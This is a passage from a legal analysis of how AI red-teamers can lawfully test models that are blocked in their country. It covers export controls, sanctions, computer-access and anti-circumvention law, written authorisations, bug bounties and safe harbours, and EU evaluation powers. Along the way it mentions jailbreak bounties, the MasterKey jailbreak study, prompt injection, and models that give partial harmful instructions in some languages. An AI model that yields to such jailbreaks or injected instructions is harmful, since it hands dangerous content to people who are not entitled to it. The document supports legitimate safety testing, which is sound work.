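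A contract claim can succeed against a company, as the later history of *hiQ* shows. hiQ had probably won on the CFAA, but in November 2022 it lost on LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts, and it then accepted a judgment for $500,000. AI providers have been less willing to sue. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that no AI company had tried to enforce its terms of use with damages or an injunction, only by suspending accounts. They suspected that the companies doubted they would win. Cost is probably enough to deter them, because suing an individual abroad could cost a company more than the defendant could ever pay, while suspending an account takes a few seconds and needs no evidence.

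### Is sending a prompt an export?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of commercial technology under the Export Administration Regulations. A company may need a licence to send controlled software abroad. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export".

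For most of the internet's history, BIS did not regard remote use as an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau took this view of cloud computing in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. The bureau also applied it to software on an American server, provided foreign users couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Sending prompts to a hosted model fits that description well.

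On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department departed from it by sending Anthropic a letter that required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for everyone.

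Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends private letters of this kind about semiconductors and particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one so broad. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to jailbreak the models. Anthropic considered these jailbreaks minor and common to other companies' models. If Anthropic is right about the government's concern, the kind of flaw red-teamers look for led to a worldwide shutdown.

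The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, yet covered all foreign nationals. It also questions whether answering a prompt "releases" a model. In 2016 BIS said that "potential access" to technology isn't a release because it reveals nothing. A user never sees a model's weights, architecture or source code.

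Commerce could reply that access to a model is nearly as good as possession, because a rival can distill it by training its own model on enough of its answers. But Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that machines run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't create a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't either. This argument is good for a single user with a chat window but less convincing for an operation that has already extracted millions of answers, although that operation still has only the answers and not the model.

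The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different theory, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. The June letter didn't rely on this theory because it targeted the models, not their answers. But the theory could matter to a red-teamer who tests whether a model will reveal weapons designs. If it does, she may hold controlled information that isn't already public, and she could need a licence to send it to a colleague in another country.

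A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. A week later, Commerce withdrew the restrictions after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Commerce wrote in its letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). No court is known to have decided whether access to a model is an export. Commerce could send another such letter at any time, and a user might learn of it only when the service stopped.

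### The November 2026 rule and the bills in Congress

In mid-November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, which it said was meant to stop people from getting round chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November and concerns chips and servers, not models. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

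"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. It isn't clear that answering a customer's prompts counts as providing computing power, but no individual tester would come near the threshold. The duty also falls on those who supply the chips or run the data centre. The same rule removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position on remote use without overturning it.

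Several bills in Congress would go further, but none appears to be law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would give Commerce express power over some remote access to controlled items, which would partly fix the weakness in the June letter. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, was introduced on 26 June. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report to Commerce suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

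The bill most likely to affect testers is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use export controls and sanctions against foreign organisations that copy American models through their outputs. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed it (虎嗅网, *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”*, 2026). But nearly three weeks later, a Taiwanese report mentioned only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it unopposed (何, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, 2026). On 15 November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass the bill (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

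何 reports that critics think the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a provider's terms, private contracts that the company can rewrite at any time. They want it to require deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction of a model's abilities, and to protect safety research expressly. They have a point, because a laboratory that uses several accounts to send a model fifty thousand test prompts can look much like one that is copying the model. The two differ in what they do with the answers. The bill would also create a public list of attackers, and the critics fear that the government would compile it from AI companies' accusations without independent evidence.

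Another bipartisan bill, from October, would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The White House has declared foreign distillation a national security threat in a memorandum. By 何's account, the memorandum describes the CFAA and trade-secret law as inadequate against large-scale extraction. Part of the reason, according to 虎嗅网, is that American prosecutors have trouble reaching offenders abroad.

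### Sanctions

Sanctions come from a different agency, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and cover services as well as goods, so they apply whether or not a prompt is an export. American companies generally may not provide services to people in Iran, Cuba, North Korea or the occupied regions of Ukraine, or to anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, unless an exemption or licence applies. OFAC has licensed some internet communication services for Iranians, but it is uncertain how far that covers a chatbot.

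China and Russia are not under a complete embargo of this kind. Someone who uses Claude in Shanghai doesn't break American sanctions merely by being there. For Russia, Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC's rules restrict certain cloud-based services. Anthropic's terms are broader than the sanctions and forbid customers to give access to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts the supply of goods, software and technology but generally not services. A researcher at a listed Chinese university who prompted a hosted model would breach the terms but might not break any export rule.

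Sanctions law mainly targets the provider, which can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know where the user was. But a foreigner can also be liable for causing an American company to violate sanctions. In 2017 a Singaporean firm, CSE TransTel, paid about $12 million because its payments for work in Iran had led banks to break American sanctions. A tester in Tehran who disguises her location does something comparable on a much smaller scale. Civil penalties can reach several hundred thousand dollars per violation, and a wilful violation can carry up to twenty years in prison.

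### Did the Chinese firms break the law?

The *Financial Times* also reported on 2 July 2026 that Ant's and ByteDance's indirect use of Claude broke Anthropic's terms but neither American nor Chinese law, according to Free Press Journal and *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Ant gave its staff corporate accounts, which they reached through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance did not arrange access but let engineers claim personal subscriptions as expenses, according to five employees cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. The engineers reportedly used VPNs.

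The report seems right about export control. BIS has long treated remote use of hosted software as outside its rules. The June letter concerned two models that Anthropic had switched off for everyone, and the November rule didn't yet exist. China is not under a general embargo, so the sanctions rules don't change the result unless a particular user was on a sanctions list.

The statement is too broad on computer access. If Anthropic had never banned Ant or its staff individually, *Power Ventures* supports the view that they only broke Anthropic's terms. But anyone who lost an account, understood why, and came back through a VPN under another name could face a credible CFAA claim. The outcome would depend on what Anthropic told each user and when.

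The newspaper's statement about Chinese law is also doubtful on VPNs, so a red-teamer in China shouldn't rely on it as legal clearance. China requires international internet traffic to use state-approved channels, and police there have fined individuals for using unapproved VPNs. A large company can lease an approved international line for its own offices, so Ant's intranet may have been lawful even if an engineer's private VPN was not. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are less of a problem because they regulate services offered to the public, not a company's internal use.

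### Which risks matter most

The table ranks the risks, most likely first, for an individual who gets past a regional block to test a model. The ranking applies if she pays for her own access, doesn't resell it and doesn't train a rival model.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the account | High | Low: fees and perhaps test records | Scripts, shared accounts, many prompts |
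| Contract claim | Low | Moderate: small provable losses, but high legal costs | Free credit, resale, distillation |
| Civil computer-access claim | Low | Moderate to high: the provider's investigation costs and an injunction | Returning after a personal ban |
| Section 1201 claim | Very low | Moderate: $200 to $2,500 in statutory damages per act | Selling tools or services for evasion |
| Prosecution for unauthorised access | Very low | High: possible prison and a criminal record | Stolen credentials, damage, a demand for money |
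| Sanctions or export penalties | Very low in most countries | Highest: very large fines, or up to 20 years for wilful violations | Being in an embargoed country or on a US list |

Ranking these risks by severity instead of likelihood would nearly reverse the order. The likelihoods are estimates, since people who settle quietly don't appear in court records, and a tester's own country may add other risks. Two facts change the ranking more than any choice of technique: a personal ban moves the computer-access claim up to second place, and being in an embargoed country makes sanctions the first thing to check.

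## Whose permission makes a red-teamer authorised, and what does it cover?

A red-teamer who gets past a technical check needs permission from the company that owns the copyright in the software it protects, and from whoever controls the computers that run that software. The provider of a hosted model is often both, so its written consent can remove most of the legal risk. Permission from a client, a university or a foreign government usually removes very little. But a provider that lets someone look for harmful answers hasn't necessarily agreed to let her hide her location.

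### The copyright owner and whoever controls the computer

Under Section 1201, the relevant permission comes from the copyright owner. Under computer-access laws such as the CFAA and the UK's Computer Misuse Act, it comes from whoever controls access to the computer or its contents, normally the company that runs it. A tester can have one of these permissions without the other.

The permission also has to cover the act of circumvention. In *Universal City Studios v Corley* (2001), a case about software that decrypted DVDs, the defendants argued that anyone who buys a disc has the studio's authority to watch it. The Second Circuit, a US appeals court, rejected this argument because the statute protects people with authority to decrypt a film, not just to view it. On that reasoning, a subscription gives a user authority to prompt a model but not to bypass its access check.

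American and Australian law can differ on who has to prove permission. In *Chamberlain*, a case about garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required the company that sued to show that the access was unauthorised. In Australia the defendant must prove that she had permission, so a tester who might face a claim there needs a record of her permission that she can still produce years later.

### Permission from a client, a university or a government

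Suppose a bank in Frankfurt has an API account with Anthropic and hires a red-teamer in Shanghai to test Claude. The bank can authorise her to access its own systems but not Anthropic's, because it is only a customer there. Anthropic's regional policy also excludes anyone physically in China. If the bank gives her its API key, the key may work, but she still won't have Anthropic's permission.

The Ninth Circuit dealt with a similar problem in *Power Ventures*, where Facebook's users had let Power into their accounts. The judges compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe-deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank throws him out, his friend's permission doesn't entitle him to go back in. Power likewise needed consent from both the users and Facebook. The red-teamer in Shanghai is in a better position than Power if Anthropic has never banned her personally.

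A university's approval has even less effect. An ethics committee decides whether a study treats its participants properly, and it has no rights over the provider's software or servers. Its approval is still evidence of good faith, which may influence a prosecutor or a sentencing judge.

Some governments have exempted their own testers. Section 1201 has an exception for lawfully authorised investigative, protective, information-security or intelligence work by American federal, state and local officials, and by people under contract to those governments. Australia has a similar exception for its own governments' work on law enforcement, national security or a statutory function. Neither exception covers a tester hired by the Kenyan or Chinese government. The CFAA's exception covers only law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, so a red-teamer hired by an American standards agency would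 still need the provider's consent under the CFAA, even if Section 1201 exempted her.

### When the model's owner and its deployer disagree

Many people reach a model through a deployer, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product. It matters which of the two companies gives permission, as the 2024 US rulemaking on AI research showed. The petitioners' draft exemption, reproduced in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), covered testing on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer system "with the authorization of the owner or operator". The U.S. Copyright Office replied that this condition would make the exemption unnecessary for a hosted model. If the provider owns the software and has authorised the bypass, the bypass isn't circumvention under the statute. NTIA wanted to drop the condition because the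 researchers who needed the exemption were those without permission.

The condition would have mattered where one company owns the model and another runs it. HackerOne, which runs programmes that let organisations invite outsiders to report flaws, raised this situation in the rulemaking. Suppose a hospital runs a licensed model on its own servers and invites red-teamers to test it, but the model's developer objects. The hospital's consent is enough under the CFAA because the hospital owns the computers. But the hospital can't give the copyright owner's authority unless the developer's licence lets it. The draft exemption would have removed the need for that authority, because the hospital is the operator.

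The Copyright Office thought HackerOne's actual concern was the reverse case, in which the developer runs a research programme but the deployer hasn't joined it. The developer's consent defeats a Section 1201 claim over the model, but the deployer may own copyright in the software around it. That consent also doesn't authorise the tester to access the deployer's computers, and the draft exemption wouldn't have helped, because the deployer, which operates them, hadn't agreed. The Office didn't resolve either case because HackerOne had mentioned them only briefly and without evidence.

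A developer's permission has similar limits when the developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. A tester in Shanghai may have a licence to run her own copy, but the licence doesn't oblige a hosting company to give her access to its servers.

### Does permission to test include permission to appear elsewhere?

A provider's permission to send prompts that seek harmful answers usually doesn't cover bypassing its regional restrictions. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the case of an American Express employee who was entitled to open certain customers' accounts but had opened others and passed on the details for fraud. The judges held that permission to see some of the data wasn't permission to see the rest. Similarly, a provider's consent to harmful prompts concerns what a tester asks, which is a separate matter from who may use the model.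 Anthropic's stated worries about espionage and distillation would still apply to a person who also sent it useful safety reports.

Some permissions are broad enough for a tester to argue that they lift regional restrictions. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text for companies to adopt, exempts good-faith research from "any relevant restriction" in a company's terms that might interfere with it. A company that adopts it also promises not to sue over bypassing technological measures. A tester could argue that a regional restriction interferes with her research more than any other rule, because it stops her from starting. But the exemption applies only "on a limited basis", and HackerOne explains that adopting the statement doesn't change which systems a programme covers. The company could reply that it meant to relax its rules on testing methods and never agreed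 to admit people it doesn't serve. The company's reading seems better, though a judge might hold the vague wording against the company because it adopted the statement.

A red-teamer has a stronger argument for using a VPN if location is part of the test. Suppose she is in London, has a valid account, and wants to know whether a model gives worse medical advice to people who seem to be in India, where the provider also offers it. If she uses a VPN to find out, she gets nothing that the provider meant to keep from her. She should still ask the provider first, because its terms may ban VPNs everywhere.

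The scope of the permission also depends on what the provider knew when it agreed. If it accepts a tester who has given her address in Moscow and issues her an account for the project, it has probably consented to her working from Moscow, but not necessarily to her using a VPN.

### What a written authorisation should state

GitHub, which hosts software projects, pays outsiders who report flaws, and the terms of this bug bounty are a good model. They treat research that follows GitHub's policy as authorised under both the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any claim for circumventing GitHub's technological measures. They also waive conflicting site rules, but only for that research. *Safe Harbor*, a free template from the disclose.io project, also addresses anti-hacking law, anti-circumvention law and terms of service separately. Each of the three needs its own wording,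 because permission under one doesn't guarantee permission under the others.

GitHub's terms don't mention location. A red-teamer whom a regional restriction would otherwise exclude needs a more detailed document:

| Point | What the document should state |
|---|---|
| Signatory | That the company owns the software or can license it, that it controls the servers, and that the person signing can bind it |
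| Affiliates | Which companies in the group consent, including any foreign subsidiary that runs the service |
| Cloud hosts | Whether the permission covers the model on another company's cloud, and whether that company agrees |
| Testers | Their names and employers, and any owner of the employer who would trigger an ownership rule |
| Places | The countries they may work from, with an express waiver of the regional restriction |
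| IP addresses | The addresses they will use, or whether they may use a VPN and which countries they may appear to be in |
| Accounts | Which accounts they may use, and whom to call if an automated system suspends one |
| Methods | The models and products they may test, the kinds of prompt, and whether they may use scripts |
| Dates | When the permission starts and ends, and how the company can withdraw it |

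A document this precise can be too narrow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside AI companies, warns that restrictive terms could keep them from pursuing unexpected findings. The agreement should therefore name someone who can extend the permission quickly. The paper also says the agreement should cover security and the evaluators' independence, and suggests controls such as company-managed devices and activity logs.

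The document should authorise the testing rather than only promise not to sue, because such a promise binds only the company that makes it. GitHub warns that it can't bind third parties, and a prosecutor may ignore the promise. But if the company authorised the access, a prosecutor can't easily prove that it was unauthorised. Neither kind of document replaces an export or sanctions licence, or permission under the law of the tester's own country.

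### Bug bounties and research-access programmes

Providers already invite some outside testing, but often for one product or one kind of flaw. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March that accepts reports of serious abuse and safety problems even if they aren't security vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers data theft and prompt injection by third parties, who hide instructions in material the model will read.

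OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) tested safeguards against biological misuse by offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all of the programme's five biosafety questions. The invitation covered GPT-5.5 only in one desktop application, so it didn't cover trying the same prompt on the ChatGPT website. In a later round for GPT-5.6, OpenAI required applicants to have a ChatGPT account already and to sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. Someone in an unsupported country can't open an account within OpenAI's terms, so she can't meet the account requirement.

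CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes a third route, OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers. OpenAI vets the members and commissions their work, and some do only five to ten hours of it a year.

Anthropic's disclosure programme on HackerOne invites reports about its infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its scope. It gives an email address for reporting those, but an offer to read reports isn't clearly permission to go looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic also runs private bounty programmes that cover flaws in its models, according to its Transparency Hub. A tester invited to one of these has much better evidence of consent than one who relies on the email address.

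Research-access programmes mostly give researchers free or cheaper use of a model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the published terms of programmes that African AI projects had used. OpenAI and Anthropic both tied access to a particular project and still applied their usage policies. None of the programmes offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial ones had public rules on what researchers could publish. API credit only pays for the prompts, so a tester who plans to break the usage policy or work from an unsupported country needs separate permission.

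### Voluntary safe harbours

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. They thought access programmes were a poor substitute, because a company could favour researchers who shared the company's values or knew its staff. To keep ordinary abusers from claiming protection, they suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a research account, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. A company that adopted this plan would still have to decide whether a university in an unsupported country could take part.

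More than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter supporting the proposal, but in February 2025 Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. HackerOne had also urged the Justice Department to extend its charging policy to AI research on non-security harms. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that HackerOne turned to industry when no further guidance came.

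HackerOne (2026) launched its AI safe harbour in January. Companies that adopt it agree to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised;
- refrain from legal action against the researcher;
- grant limited exemptions from their terms of service;
- support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

The framework applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a deployer adopts it, a tester still has no permission from the provider whose model the deployer uses. The launch announcement mentioned Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but named no AI provider that had adopted the new framework.

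The value of a safe harbour also depends on who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne says a company shouldn't decide this alone and can't remove the protection retroactively. But Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over good faith in its disclosure programme on HackerOne, and GitHub's terms contain a similar clause. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if the researcher follows its policy. A tester who hid her location without asking the provider first would give it an easy reason to decide against her.

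*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also proposes protecting researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, but only if they test under published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Providers could promise much of this by contract without waiting for legislation.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten American state measures on frontier AI, four of which had become law, and found no safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. Connecticut's law comes closest, because it defines a cyberattack as covering only access that lacks or exceeds authorisation. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack under that law, but the definition doesn't stop a provider from treating the test as misuse of its model.

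### Agreements with government AI institutes

A few testers get access through government institutes. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organisations that have tested its models. It includes these arrangements in its voluntary commitments, so the permission comes from Anthropic and covers only what Anthropic agreed to. An outside researcher who helps an institute should check whether the institute's agreement covers contractors and the country she works in.

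Membership of an international network doesn't guarantee access either. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises in which government institutes from several countries tested models. For the July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether that was the two countries' choice. Either way, a red-teamer in Nairobi can't assume that working with the Kenyan institute gives her permission to use a provider's model.

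### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, even if the provider objects. The Commission can evaluate a model to check that its provider is complying with the Act, if documents and other information haven't settled the matter. It can also investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. It may ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the work. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

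Article 92 lets a red-teamer appointed by the Commission test the model on the terms of the Commission's request. It gives other testers no rights. Even an appointed red-teamer has no licence to bypass a geo-block, because the Commission's remedy when a provider refuses access is to fine the provider.

Article 92 probably doesn't apply to a model that a provider withholds from the whole EU. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. A model sold in Germany but not Portugal is on the EU market, so the Commission can evaluate it. The Commission generally can't evaluate a model sold only in the United States. Access from Europe through a VPN probably doesn't change that, because the provider hasn't supplied the model to the EU market in any ordinary sense.

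A provider can't avoid the Act merely by withholding the API. If it sells an app in Europe that runs on its own model, the recitals treat the model as being on the market too. If the original developer clearly excluded the EU but another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company counts as the model's provider under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The Commission would then have to seek access from that company, which may not have the source code.

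The Act also covers some foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. But that rule applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, whereas Article 92 applies to the models inside them. The rule is therefore a weak basis for evaluating a model that nobody offers in Europe.

Outside evaluators may get more help from the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code expects providers to give third-party evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the code doesn't make clear what this means in practice, and proposes a set of access levels to define it. A tester can cite the code when she asks for access, but it doesn't give her permission if the provider refuses.

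### Permanent exceptions for security testing and encryption research

Section 1201 has a permanent exception for security testing, which doesn't depend on the three-yearly rulemaking. It covers a person who has authorisation from a computer's owner or operator and accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. The testing must not infringe copyright or break another law, such as the CFAA.

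The permanent exception for security testing suits a consultant whom a provider hires to find out whether one customer can read another's conversations. It fits behavioural testing badly, because biased or harmful answers may not count as a security flaw. Even the Justice Department's computer crime section told the Copyright Office in 2024 that the similar temporary exemption might be too narrow for research outside security. A court applying the permanent exception must also consider whether the tester used her findings only to improve the operator's security or shared them directly with the developer. That factor favours a consultant who reports privately over a researcher who wants to warn the public about a model.

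Australia's exception for security testing has a similar purpose but requires permission from the computer's owner and doesn't mention its operator. Many AI providers rent their servers from cloud companies. Read literally, the exception would require a tester to get the cloud company's permission even if the provider had already agreed. An Australian court might avoid this by treating the provider as the owner of the "computer system", but a careful tester would ask both companies for permission. The tester would also have to show that her sole purpose was to test the system's security.

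The exceptions for encryption research are less strict about permission. In both countries, a researcher who has lawfully obtained a copy of a work may circumvent an access control to study flaws in encryption, provided she meets the other conditions. She must try in good faith to get the owner's permission, but a refusal doesn't disqualify her. These exceptions don't help a red-teamer whom a provider has turned away if she wants to test whether a hosted model gives dangerous answers, because she has no copy of the model and isn't studying flaws in encryption.

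## How can a red-teamer lawfully test a model restricted where they work?

A red-teamer's safest course is to get the provider's written permission to connect from the country where she works. If the provider refuses, a partner in a supported country can run the test for her, or she can study a model that its developer lets her download. These substitutes don't always answer her question. A partner in Paris, for example, sees only what the provider serves there.

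### When location affects the result

In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. In response, Musk's social network X said it had stopped all users from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It also said it would geo-block the creation of such pictures "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", DW reported. X did not at first make clear which places it meant, according to SpaceDaily, though TechSpot named the UK as one.

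Journalists tried the feature the next day. According to PBS, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and on the separate Grok website. Matthews (2026) reports that staff at The Verge could also still edit images. Matthews adds that Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics could still generate photorealistic nudity on the Grok website, which X's announcement hadn't mentioned.

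These checks showed that the restrictions had gaps, but not whether the geo-block worked. If Grok makes a picture for a reporter in a country where the block doesn't apply, that doesn't show what it would do in London. To find out, someone has to send the same request from both places, and no published country-by-country check of the Grok block is known. The Law Society of Ireland's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* reports an objection from Rachel Morrogh, who runs the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, that people could easily get around the restrictions with a VPN. A tester inside a blocked country could check that. Morrogh also pointed out that users elsewhere could still alter pictures of people in the protected countries, which needs no test because it follows from the design of any geo-block.

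Language can also change a model's answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government institutes of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and human annotators judged the answers. The models' safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, even in Mandarin and Japanese, but every language stayed within roughly 10% to 15% of the English result. Most of the figures come from a single run, so small differences between languages may not be meaningful. In Cantonese, Malay and some other languages, a model sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

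A Cantonese speaker in Toronto could have found the same thing, so testing in another language is a reason to involve local experts but rarely a reason to use a VPN. Testers also rarely need a VPN when they can name the place in the prompt. *Place Matters* (2025) did this to compare answers to legal questions about Los Angeles, London and Sydney. *Location Not Found* (2026) examined whether multilingual models give the right answer for a particular place or default to the American one. No known study keeps the prompt the same while varying the location that the provider detects. If a provider adjusts its filters or hidden instructions by country, only such a study would reveal it.

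Regulators face a different problem, since they may want to examine a model before its provider has given them access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute soon tested a preview version and published its assessment, while it was unclear whether the EU had access at all, according to The Decoder. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, IAPP reported. By September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. OpenAI gave ENISA its own new model within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

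A VPN wouldn't have shortened the wait for Mythos, because Anthropic chose which organisations could use it. Restrictions by organisation seem to be replacing restrictions by region. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, apparently mostly because of data-protection law. In the first five months of 2026 they withheld no publicly released model from either market, but they offered several models only to selected organisations.

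### MasterKey and Baidu's Ernie

*MasterKey* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to compare chatbots from different countries, was limited by account suspensions. The team, from universities in Singapore, Australia and the United States, collected 85 jailbreak prompts and tried them on two OpenAI models, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They left Baidu's Ernie out of this main experiment partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks, so they couldn't run enough trials. There were also few jailbreak prompts in Chinese, and simply translating the English ones might have made them less effective. The team included Ernie in a later test of prompts they had generated automatically.

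The providers have long since replaced all these models, so the success rates are only of historical interest. But the team did manage a smaller comparison that included Ernie, asking each provider's chatbot five questions on each of ten kinds of forbidden content. Ernie was the only one whose provider banned content harmful to "national security and unity", and the only one that enforced such a ban, which tests of American chatbots alone could not have shown.

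Baidu suspended the researchers' accounts for their prompts, not their location. A tester who gets past a geo-block can therefore still lose her account the same day for jailbreaking. Permission to connect from a restricted country is of little use unless the provider also stops its automated systems from closing her account.

### Which country's law applies?

Suppose a red-teamer in Berlin uses a VPN relay in Canada to reach a Californian provider's model on a server in Oregon. More than one country's law can apply to her, because copyright, contract and criminal law each have their own rules about where they apply.

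The contract is the easiest part, because Anthropic's commercial terms set the governing law by where the customer resides. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law, and an arbitrator in Dublin decides most disputes. For everyone else, the terms specify California law and an arbitrator in San Francisco. Irish law therefore governs the Berlin tester's contract, even though she uses a Canadian relay. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms for the EEA and Switzerland also specify Irish law, but consumers can bring disputes in their local courts under local law.

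A choice-of-law clause can't displace criminal law or export controls. The consumer terms also apply Irish law to non-contractual claims, but under EU rules a court generally decides a copyright claim under the law of the country for which the owner seeks protection, whatever the contract says. A provider that complained of circumvention in Germany would probably have to rely on German copyright law, though it is less clear that circumvention counts as a copyright claim under this rule.

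The best guide to the territorial reach of Section 1201 is *Superama Corporation, Inc. v. Tokyo Broadcasting System Television, Inc* (2022). Superama, an American promoter, posted a YouTube video of a sumo tournament held in California. It accused TBS, a Japanese broadcaster, of getting past YouTube's technical protection, downloading the video and showing 125 seconds of it on Japanese television. Superama's first lawsuit, for ordinary infringement, failed because the infringing acts took place in Japan. In the 2022 case, a federal trial court in California dismissed its circumvention claim for much the same reason.

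The Ninth Circuit partly reversed that ruling in 2024. The judges agreed that Section 1201 doesn't cover conduct wholly abroad, but they held that the ban on circumvention is about "the location of the lock, not the location of the tool". If the protection was on servers in the United States, as Superama alleged, TBS could be liable even though it acted from Japan. Superama still had to give more detail about how and where the circumvention happened. The decision is unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent.

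A trial judge in California went further in *Cadence v Yunjing* on 17 March 2026, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. A Chinese maker of robot vacuum cleaners and its subsidiaries had allegedly used cracked copies of Cadence's chip-design software, downloaded from a website outside the United States. Cadence's access control had two parts, a program on the customer's own server and a licence file that Cadence kept in California. The judge let the Section 1201 claim proceed because the file was in California. She also held that the court had jurisdiction over the Chinese companies, because they allegedly knew that their conduct would affect Cadence there and because the cracked installer had automatically clicked "I agree" to terms that named California's courts. The post supports the result but describes its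 implications as "sweeping", since American copyright owners could claim protection worldwide by running part of an access control through an American server.

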